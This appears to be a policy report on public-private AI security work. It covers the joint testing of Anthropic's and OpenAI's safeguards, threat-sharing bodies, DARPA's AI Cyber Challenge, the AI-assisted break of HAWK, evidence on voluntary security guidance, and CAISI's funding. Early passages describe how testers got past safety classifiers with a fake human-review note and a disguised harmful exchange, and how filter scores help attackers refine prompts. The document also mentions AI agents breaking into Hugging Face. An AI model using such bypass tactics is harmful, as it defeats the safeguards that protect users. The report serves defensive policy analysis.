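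Anthropic worked with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could get past early versions by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the text. Anthropic patched that flaw. Another attack disguised a whole harmful exchange so that the filters missed it, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the general weakness. The redesign was probably more useful than the patch, because an attacker could get around the patch with new wording.

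The British institute also spent several months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its staff met with OpenAI's about once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some filters. According to OpenAI, the institute believed that by the end of the testing, developing an attack that worked on all kinds of forbidden requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI can ban accounts that keep setting off warnings.

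### From reported attacks to shared knowledge

OpenAI's quick repair protected OpenAI's customers. Other companies that make agents could have similar flaws, and they need some way to learn about them.

MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking. ATLAS breaks an attack into tactics, which are what the attacker wants at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways to get it. Its case studies cover both real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. One describes people in China who got past a tax system's facial recognition and used the system to issue fake invoices. A bank that checks customers' faces can look up the techniques and try them on its own system. Such case studies show that incidents reach the catalogue, but any resulting improvement in a bank's security usually has to be inferred.

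A catalogue is too slow to help with an attack that is already happening. On 14 January 2025 CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a set of voluntary processes for sharing information (CISA, 2025). CISA developed it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with companies, for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. If the maker of the invoice assistant noticed a new attack, it could tell CISA, which could warn other companies. The playbook shows that this route exists, but not how many companies use it.

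The government also planned an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, through which companies in the industry would exchange warnings about attacks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to set it up. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA said only that there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In early December 2026 there was still no public sign that the centre had opened.

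Part of the difficulty is that a new centre would overlap with existing bodies. The technology industry's own centre argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing centres. Banks, for example, already have one, and would want it to tell them about an attack on a bank's AI assistant. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also sees a resemblance between the new centre and the vulnerability clearinghouse in the June 2026 executive order. But a clearinghouse that coordinates patches would be less useful against prompt injection, where there may be a hostile phrase to report but nothing to patch.

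CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in March that the administration's plans also rely heavily on the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information. On 12 November, with that law again close to expiring, the White House's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). CISA, which wrote the playbook, had been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts said this could make it harder to work with critical infrastructure operators, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026).

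### What helps a finding travel

Access to the real system made the biggest difference in the joint tests. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the companies for sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic gave testers several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it. Anthropic also showed them the score its filters gave each text. A tester who sees the score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 knows a new wording is helping, while an outsider sees only that the filter blocked both versions. Real attackers would not have this much access, but it helps testers find weaknesses sooner.

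People who move between institutions bring knowledge that is hard to get from a paper. Edoardo Debenedetti was the lead author of AgentDojo, the ETH Zurich test that CAISI used in its hijacking experiments, and later of the paper on CaMeL, a defence he developed with researchers at Google. He and his colleagues already knew in detail how agents fail, and could use AgentDojo to evaluate CaMeL.

Open code lets a tool outlive its funding, but only if someone still wants to use it. DARPA requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the programme was ending. ART already had a home at the Linux Foundation and users outside the programme, and its use by the Pentagon's testers was another reason to maintain it. Armory was just as free to download, so having a specific user who needs the tool for a task, such as checking a model before the Army buys it, seems to help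 more than a public release alone.

OpenAI would probably not have shown CAISI an unreleased product if its weaknesses could be made public immediately. But developers of competing agents need the technical details to check their own products for the same flaws, and OpenAI's account, published about two months after the tests, is too general for that. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker a deadline to fix them, commonly 90 days, and then publish the details. Testing agreements could include a similar deadline, with exceptions for flaws that the developer can't yet fix.

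Guidance takes longer to produce than a repair. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, CISA, the NSA and NIST's AI centre took about three months to publish advice on securing tests of such agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which the agencies discuss that summer's incidents, so the link between the incidents and the advice is documented. Three months is quick for joint guidance, and the agencies were responding to break-ins that had embarrassed several large companies. CAISI's hijacking experiments caused no such alarm, and almost two years after them NIST still hasn't published a draft of its control overlay for agents.

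### A prize contest with working tools

DARPA has also tried to get research into use faster by paying for finished tools. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 with the government's health research agency ARPA-H, used AI to repair ordinary software rather than to protect AI systems, but its approach is worth comparing with GARD's.

Teams had to build systems that found flaws in open-source software and fixed them without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers cut 42 teams to seven, then ran the finalists' systems for about 143 hours in August 2025. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing, plus credits for using language models. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, such as the network tool Wireshark. They wrote most of these flaws by hand so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data.

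A patch earned up to six points and a demonstration of a flaw earned only two, because software maintainers benefit more from a repair than another bug report. A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program. In the semifinal, teams could submit patches only for flaws they had demonstrated themselves. In the final, the organisers tested patches against the demonstrations from all seven teams, so a patch that stopped only its own team's example could fail.

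The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43, or 68 percent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of them, all in programs written in Java. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows no patches for the real flaws in C programs, where memory errors are common.

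DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be a repair, a demonstration of a flaw, or an assessment of someone else's bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. This overstates the cost per flaw of using one system, because several teams often worked on the same flaw. Neither figure includes two years of engineers' time or the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

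DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the announcement. DARPA also promised to release the test programs and competition data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits. To avoid producing more tools without users, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on.

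### A contest that invites attacks before adoption

NIST uses a different method to choose cryptographic standards. It invites designs from around the world, publishes them in full, and lets anyone attack them for several years before it adopts any. In 2022 it requested additional digital signature schemes that would stay secure against quantum computers. Developers also use digital signatures to sign models.

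HAWK, one of the entries, had small, 555-byte signatures that were quick to make and check. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a cryptographer's slides, many people saw it as a successor to Falcon, a scheme that NIST had already selected. In December 2025, Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, written on NIST's behalf, encouraged further attacks on the candidates. In 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* listed HAWK among the designs that had passed 18 months of evaluation.

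Anthropic published a much better attack on 28 July 2026. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of finding the shortest distance between points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can recover a secret key by solving that problem in far fewer dimensions than HAWK's designers had assumed. For the version with n = 512, the grid has 257 dimensions. The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving that number roughly halves the exponent. For example, a calculation of 2<sup>120</sup> steps, which no computer could finish, would shrink to about 2<sup>60</sup>.

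Anthropic says one researcher and the Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 worth of computing. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme on 29 July. Their confirmation is convincing because they had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the proof. No product depended on HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace it.

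| | AI Cyber Challenge | NIST's cryptography contest |
|---|---|---|
| What entrants submit | Working systems that find and repair flaws | Published designs with precise security claims |
| Who tests them | The organisers, helped by rival teams' demonstrations | Anyone who wants to |
| Main reward | Prize money | Adoption as a standard |
| When testing ends | After a fixed final round | After several years, though anyone can continue |
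| What others can use | Free software, which still needs users | A standard that products can adopt |

### What AI security could copy

GARD borrowed some of this openness. Draper said the programme was "taking a page from cryptography", and Google contributed deliberately broken defences so that researchers could practise finding faults. But GARD did not end with officials choosing one design and dropping another, as they do at NIST. NIST could add such a decision by announcing that its control overlay for agents will recommend only defences that have survived a public contest.

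Such a contest would need an exact definition of failure. This is easy in cryptography, because an attacker either recovers the key or doesn't. With an AI assistant, judges could disagree about whether it obeyed a hostile instruction, but not about whether it sent an invoice to an address that its owner had not approved. The organisers could write a few dozen rules of this second kind and count every violation.

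They could take two scoring rules from the AI Cyber Challenge. One is to test each defence against every team's attacks, since attacks that beat the strongest models in last year's hijacking competition often worked on others. The other is to require the protected system to keep working, as the patched programs had to, so that an assistant can't win by refusing to open any email.

Publishing every detail suits some AI defences better than others. CaMeL doesn't depend on secrecy, so its design can be public. But an attacker with a copy of a trained filter can practise on it privately until something gets through. The organisers could publish a filter's design and give the filter itself only to vetted attackers, much as Anthropic did with CAISI and AISI.

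The contest would also have to be repeated, because AI systems change much faster than cryptographic standards. Any approval should name the version tested and carry an expiry date. Human experts failed to break HAWK for years, and then one researcher broke it with a new AI model. Organisers should therefore give contestants the most capable models available for finding attacks, and run the contest again when better ones appear. At $100,000 each, a public agency could afford several attempts like the one on HAWK every year.

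## Do organisations follow voluntary guidance, and does it help?

A safeguard in official guidance protects nobody until an organisation uses it. Debates about whether voluntary guidance works often confuse three questions: whether organisations say they follow it, whether they do, and whether following it reduces successful attacks. For example, a company with an AI invoice assistant may tell its customers that it follows NIST's advice on limiting access when a manager has only downloaded the document. Even if the company has restricted what the assistant can send, attackers may succeed as often as before because the restriction is in the wrong place. Surveys mostly measure what organisations say. Finding out what they do requires an inspection, and finding out whether it helps requires counting successful attacks on similar organisations that did and did not follow the advice.

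### Scoring the promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on AI developers. It looked for evidence of what 16 companies had done by the end of 2024 to meet eight commitments, which included testing models with red teams, protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding people who report flaws. Seven of the companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

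Researchers split the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. Three concerned model weights: whether the company kept them in a suitably secure environment, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff whose jobs required it. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

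The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 13 for Apple to 83 for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, for which Wang and colleagues give two averages, 17 and 23 percent. The averages differ because the paper's introduction lists Palantir among the companies with no points, while its table gives Palantir all three. Either way, at least 10 companies had published nothing that earned a point. On rewarding reports of flaws, the companies averaged 34 percent.

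The overall score is a poor measure of security. Only five of the 30 indicators, those on weights and flaw reports, cover the system security commitments. A company that missed all five and met the other 25 would have scored 83 percent, the same as OpenAI. Eight companies also got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio because they made neither, which added 13 points to each total.

A zero means the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it catches disloyal employees. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to guard. A point shows only that a company described a practice, not that the practice would stop a thief. Still, at least one company earned each point for protecting weights, so the others could probably say more without helping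 attackers.

We also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Scores from before July 2023 would have helped settle this. The researchers recommend that future commitments state exactly what counts as keeping them, fit each company's role, and require published evidence. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, each company writes its own standards, so anyone scoring the companies would again have to decide what counts as compliance.

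### Organisations that use AI

Far more organisations use AI than build it. The soundest figures on these users come from the British science and technology department's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. The survey found that 31 percent were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24 percent had security practices for AI, 38 percent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 percent had no such plans.

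The 24 percent figure is a slightly unfair measure because the group includes businesses that had no AI to secure yet. About 21 percent of all businesses had adopted AI tools. Even if all the businesses with AI security practices were adopters, only about 35 percent of adopters would have had any. "Practices" could also mean anything from a tested control to a memo on chatbot use.

The results of a World Economic Forum survey, produced with the consultancy Accenture, are much more encouraging. TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks* reports that 64 percent of organisations now assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 percent a year earlier.

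The two surveys may be consistent with each other. The forum's respondents probably come from larger organisations, whereas most British businesses have fewer than ten employees. Assessing a tool once is also easier than managing it every day.

Survey answers also depend on who is asked. Heimdal, a security software company, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States in 2026. According to its announcement, which TechRound carried, 29 percent of senior American executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, but only 7 percent of the mid-level staff who manage that risk agreed. The British figures were 18 and 11 percent. A security vendor benefits from alarming results, so the percentages deserve some suspicion, but that motive explains the gap between executives and staff less well.

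None of these figures connects a practice to fewer attacks. Older programmes for ordinary cyber security have had more time to produce that kind of evidence.

### A framework and a pledge

NIST first published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 12 organisations that used the framework voluntarily. All of them reported benefits, such as identifying risks better. But organisations that choose a framework and keep using it are likely to think well of it.

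GAO had also asked the nine agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to find out how many organisations used the framework and whether their security had improved. Five of the nine had no way to determine adoption, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials said they could not report improvements partly because the framework was voluntary and they had no metrics. When GAO checked again in 2022, eight years after the framework was published, most agencies had still not done this. The government therefore did not know how widely infrastructure operators used its best-known security guidance or whether it improved their security.

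CISA's Secure by Design pledge, which 68 software companies signed in May 2024, was more specific. Each company promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of whole recurring types
- more customers installing security updates
- a published policy for outsiders who report flaws
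- detailed public reports of vulnerabilities
- records that help customers investigate break-ins

CISA let each company decide how to meet the goals of the secure-by-design pledge and how to show that it had met them. Jack Cable of CISA said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that after six months, 248 companies had signed and about 15 had published concrete reports. He thought this exceeded expectations. CISA did not plan to remove companies that made no progress, because it wanted customers to see which ones had failed to report. It also hoped that an independent group would judge the results.

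In June 2025, a month after the deadline for the first 68 companies, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies, so at least 58 of the first group were missing. The list was incomplete, since it left out Google, whose progress Cable had praised. But CISA says on the same page that it does not enforce or verify the pledge, so customers had few other ways to check companies' progress.

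Some of the reported changes were substantial. Snowflake, which stores data for other companies, said it would stop accepting a password alone by November 2025. But it already had a strong reason to do so, because in 2024 thieves had used stolen passwords to raid many of its customers' accounts. Cable claimed that companies made incremental improvements faster under the pledge than before. Testing this would require comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

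About 300 companies had signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge by April 2025, when the two officials who led the initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*, 2025). A security vendor's blog puts the number at 367 in 2026 (Bright Defense, *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*). Cybersecurity Dive described the signatures as the programme's biggest accomplishment, though they show only what companies say they will do. CISA still argues for eliminating recurring flaws at the source (Zorz, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, 2026), and Lord and Zabierek have founded their own organisation to take the work further (DiMolfetta, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, 2026).

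### Britain's Cyber Essentials

Britain has better evidence because its Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies organisations. The scheme covers firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical tests. Organisations must renew their certificates each year.

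In DSIT's survey, 17 percent of businesses had heard of the scheme and 5 percent said they held the certificate, but 24 percent reported controls in all five areas. Among large businesses, 35 percent held the certificate and 70 percent had the controls. Counting certificates would therefore miss most of the organisations that have the controls the scheme requires.

Even the 5 percent figure is doubtful, because it would mean roughly 70,000 certified businesses, and The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported just over 31,000 certified organisations in February 2024. Growth since then explains some of the gap. But 18 percent of respondents did not know whether their business held any of the main security certificates, so others may have guessed.

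*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reports that in a 2015 study of 200 known vulnerabilities, the controls mitigated 131, or 66 percent. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) gives a figure of 99 percent, citing what appears to be the same study. The higher figure may include partial mitigation. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* reports that the controls work well against remote attacks with widely available tools, which are the attacks they were designed for.

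These tests show what the controls can do when installed properly. But a certified organisation may let them lapse, or may have certified only part of its network. *Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on the scheme, notes high-profile break-ins at organisations that held the certificate at the time.

Insurance claims come closer to measuring actual harm. In October 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification were 92 percent less likely to make a claim, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme worked (UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). An earlier official figure, based on claims from 2022, was that certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. These differences are large, but they do not prove that certification caused them.

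### How a useless certificate could look effective

In this invented example, half of 4,000 firms are careful and half are careless. Each year, 1 percent of careful firms and 10 percent of careless firms make an insurance claim. The certificate has no effect, but 90 percent of careful firms get it, compared with 10 percent of careless firms.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 1,800 firms, 18 claims | 200 firms, 2 claims |
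| Careless firms | 200 firms, 20 claims | 1,800 firms, 180 claims |
| All firms | 2,000 firms, 38 claims | 2,000 firms, 182 claims |

In this example, certified firms make 79 percent fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. The difference comes from selection bias, because the firms that chose the certificate were already different. If the certificate instead halved every holder's risk, the certified firms would make 19 claims and the difference would be 90 percent. An insurer that saw only the bottom row could easily conclude that the certificate worked even if it had no effect.

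Comparing firms within each row isolates the certificate's effect. Careful firms have a claim rate of 1 percent with or without the certificate, and careless firms have a rate of 10 percent either way. Real insurers can't see carefulness directly. They can match firms by size, industry, past claims and existing safeguards, but some difference in attitude will probably remain. Comparing firms with the same policy removes differences in coverage but not in care.

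There are signs that the real scheme attracts organisations that already take security more seriously. DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. The evaluators thought certification had made holders more aware of the risks, but organisations that were already worried may also be more likely to get certified. Holders thought it highly likely that they would have installed the controls anyway, and the evaluators acknowledged that such organisations may be more inclined towards security.

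But selection alone could explain an 80 percent difference only if it were very strong. If careless firms were three times as likely to claim as careful ones, and 70 percent of careful firms and 30 percent of careless firms got certified, a useless certificate would appear to reduce claims by only a third. Together with the tests of the controls, this makes it likely that Cyber Essentials does some good, though the 92 percent figure doesn't measure how much.

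Simple comparisons of breach reports can also be biased against safeguards, making them appear to cause breaches. In DSIT's survey, 69 percent of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42 percent of businesses with fewer than ten employees, even though large businesses have far more safeguards. Large businesses are more attractive targets and are better at noticing attacks.

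### When a customer or insurer asks for it

Defenders of voluntary guidance reasonably argue that, despite the low adoption figures, it works indirectly, because customers write it into contracts, insurers ask about it, auditors check whether companies follow it, and courts use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

Cyber Essentials is a well-documented case of contracts leading organisations to adopt voluntary guidance. The British government began requiring the certificate for certain contracts in 2014. In DSIT's evaluation, 35 percent of holders said their main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it, which made this the most common reason. Holders also said that a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required the certificate. Private customers have begun to require it too. According to DSIT's survey, the share of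 large businesses that require it of their suppliers rose from 10 to 26 percent in a year.

Insurers add some pressure too. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without the certificate. Another did not find the basic standard very useful, but was considering Cyber Essentials Plus as "a means to an end" because insurers increasingly asked for it. An organisation with that attitude may do only the minimum needed to pass, but that still includes the five kinds of control.

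Advice can also reach businesses that have never heard of its source. Only 1 percent of businesses said they had sought information from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, while 27 percent named outside consultants or IT providers. A consultant who sets up a small firm's computers may follow official guidance without mentioning it. This may be one reason more businesses have the five kinds of control than have heard of Cyber Essentials.

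The US Justice Department's settlements with contractors that ignored cybersecurity clauses show that a contract can make written security requirements legally binding. It is less clear how courts will treat AI guidance, though lawyers have warned that NIST's draft AI profile could become a benchmark for reasonable care.

A supplier that must get certified to win a contract is responding to a requirement, even though no law imposes it on everyone, so its compliance supports the case for voluntary guidance less than defenders of such guidance suggest. Certification also requires a text precise enough for a customer to demand and an assessor to check. ETSI's AI security standard is precise enough, while NIST's AI overlays are still unfinished.

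### Data that would settle the question

Contract requirements can also help researchers avoid selection bias, because they push some firms into certification that would not have chosen it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a health department requires the certificate from its suppliers in 2027 and a transport department does so in 2028. During 2027, yearly claims fall from 8 to 5 per 100 health suppliers and from 8 to 7 per 100 transport suppliers. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the requirement prevented about 2 claims per 100 health suppliers. Researchers can partly check this assumption by comparing the groups' claims in earlier years.

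A randomised trial would be more convincing. The government could offer free certification to a random half of the small firms that apply, then compare claims between all the firms that got the offer and all those that did not. The trial would need many firms because claims are rare. If certification cut the yearly claim rate from 2 percent to 1 percent and every firm took up its offer, the trial would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If some firms ignored the offer, it would need more.

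AI guidance is harder to test this way. Few organisations have adopted any one AI guideline in full, and a company may never notice that someone hijacked its AI assistant. To measure whether the guidance helps, insurers and agencies would have to record AI incidents separately and count the systems in use, because ten hijackings are a much higher rate among 100 assistants than among 100,000.

Researchers could get an earlier answer by attacking the systems. They could recruit 200 companies that use AI assistants, help a random 100 limit the assistants' permissions straight away, and help the rest a year later. After six months, a red team that did not know which companies had received help would try to hijack the assistants at all 200 companies, adapting its attacks to each. The results would show whether following the advice made hijacking harder, though only insurance and incident records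 could show how much money it saved.

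## Can the partnerships stay funded and independent?

An agency running a trial that helps half of its companies now and the rest a year later must still have money and staff in a year. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so officials who displease politicians can lose their budget. Agencies that test AI models also rely on developers to supply the models and explain how the safeguards work, and they can lose that access if they displease the companies. The developers also compete with the agencies to hire the same few experts.

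### A small centre with three names

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, traces the finances of CAISI, which began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. For fiscal year 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute. In July 2024, a federal fund for modernising computer systems promised another $10 million, but agencies usually have to repay this fund in full over five years. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60 percent of the fund's money and repaid 20 percent. It is unclear whether the repayments came out of the $10 million that Congress allowed for the institute.

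Congress has not raised that sum since. It passed no new budget for 2025, which left the old amount in place, and for 2026 it again allowed "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ. Egan and colleagues put the cost of one employee at $342,000, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave almost nothing for computers. They proposed $59.2 million a year, with $34.2 million for 100 staff, $5 million for computing and the rest for contracts, grants, events and travel. Finding the flaw in the HAWK signature scheme took about $100,000 of computing, so the proposed computing budget would cover only about 50 such searches a year.

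NIST set up the institute's consortium in February 2024 so that companies, universities and civil society groups could help develop tests and guidelines. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised research agreement, which dropped references to AI safety and fairness and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the consortium continued. NIST has since done much of its consulting on AI security through open workshops, requests for comment and a Slack channel, so consortium membership probably matters less than it did.

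The centre's directors have not lasted long. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since.

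In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. That money would have to come from outside Kratsios's office, which has a total budget of $8 million, according to a House Science Committee briefing paper (2026).

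### What presidents propose and Congress passes

The administration wants CAISI to grow. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests another $16 million and 34 positions for the centre for the year that began in October 2026. This would raise the centre's budget from $11 million, by NIST's count, to $27 million. The highest salary among the new positions would be about $169,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay.

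The same request would cut most of the rest of NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) compares the request with earlier budgets and with the House's draft as of June 2026. The table is in millions of dollars and excludes local projects that members of Congress chose.

| | 2025, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | 2027, House version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratories | 857 | 844 | 729 | 725 |
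| All of NIST | 1,157 | 1,184 | 854 | 1,025 |

NIST's laboratory budget pays for CAISI and the agency's AI guidance. The House version gave the laboratories slightly less than the president had requested, so if CAISI grows, other NIST staff will have less to spend. The president's request would take about $3 million from NIST's work on cybersecurity and privacy.

A year earlier, Congress had rejected much larger cuts. The president proposed cutting NSF by 57 percent for 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The final law gave the science agencies, mainly NASA and NSF, $33.9 billion, almost the same as in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* put this 49 percent above the president's request. But he again proposed cuts at NSF and NIST for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration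 FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. In July, Kratsios told a House committee that federal research funding would fall overall in 2027, according to Kovac's (2026) *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

An agency can lose people even when Congress protects its budget. NIST's laboratories went from 2,675 positions in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, a fall of 8 percent, while their funding fell by less than 2 percent. The AI programme, however, grew from 81 positions to 93. Repeated proposals for deep cuts probably make recruiting harder, because a scientist offered a job in spring may not know until winter whether Congress will fund it.

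The effects on AI security work have been uneven. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. NIST's control overlays are late, and there is no public sign that the planned AI information sharing centre has moved beyond the draft memo Cybersecurity Dive reported in February. Other work has continued. CAISI helped write October's advice on testing agents, and NIST published its new draft catalogue of attacks in November. NSF is also launching a centre to give more researchers access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*).

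### CISA on the sidelines

CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce under President Trump and scaled back its help for critical infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). More than 1,000 people left, including many of the agency's key experts in areas such as AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In June 2026, CISA was preparing to hire hundreds of new employees, according to *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

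CISA had already lost influence over AI policy. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had a secondary role in the response to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. An industry source said CISA employees no longer seemed empowered to work with companies as they used to.

The White House left CISA out of its Super Intelligence Force. According to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, President Trump announced that the force would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA already does much of this work, so the experts Geller quoted expected trouble with operators. A water company that has just suffered an attack may not want to call an intelligence official it has never met.

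Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, insisted in June that the agency was ready to play a leading role in the AI security work the president had just ordered. He said this four months before the force was announced, so it doesn't explain CISA's absence. The best argument for the arrangement may be that a small group of senior officials can make decisions faster than a large one, but the group still needs somebody to carry out those decisions. Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser quoted in IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), doubted that CISA had enough capacity left to build programmes that were more than "administratively complete".

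Another obstacle is operators' fear of legal consequences, which the task force discussed in November, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA's main forum for confidential talks between agencies and operators had offered some legal protection, but the Department of Homeland Security closed the forum in March 2025. Almost a year later, CISA was still developing a replacement.

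*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes one proposal to expand CISA's role, which would make it the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. The president has nominated Michael LoSapio to be CISA's next director. LoSapio is the chief information security officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government.

### Capture by companies or by politicians

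Regulatory capture happens when a body that is supposed to serve the public comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or avoid a dispute that would end a useful relationship. CAISI is not a regulator, but its staff face the same pressures. A public body can also end up serving the politicians who control its budget.

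Companies help draft much of the guidance on AI security. NIST often names their employees as authors, so readers can at least see who took part. Political influence on the wording is easier to document than corporate influence. NIST rewrote the consortium's agreement within two months of the change of president, and its 2027 budget request includes $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

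The public knows little about who may publish test results. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which it would get access to major new models before and after release, research risks jointly with the companies, and suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not cover who could publish the findings or how either side could end the arrangement. When NIST announced in September 2025 that joint tests had led to security improvements, it referred readers to the companies' websites for details.

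Developers can also choose which agencies get access. According to AlterNet's *Top government cybersecurity agency 'left behind' with no access to key software*, based on an Axios report, CISA had no access to Mythos while the NSA was testing it. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

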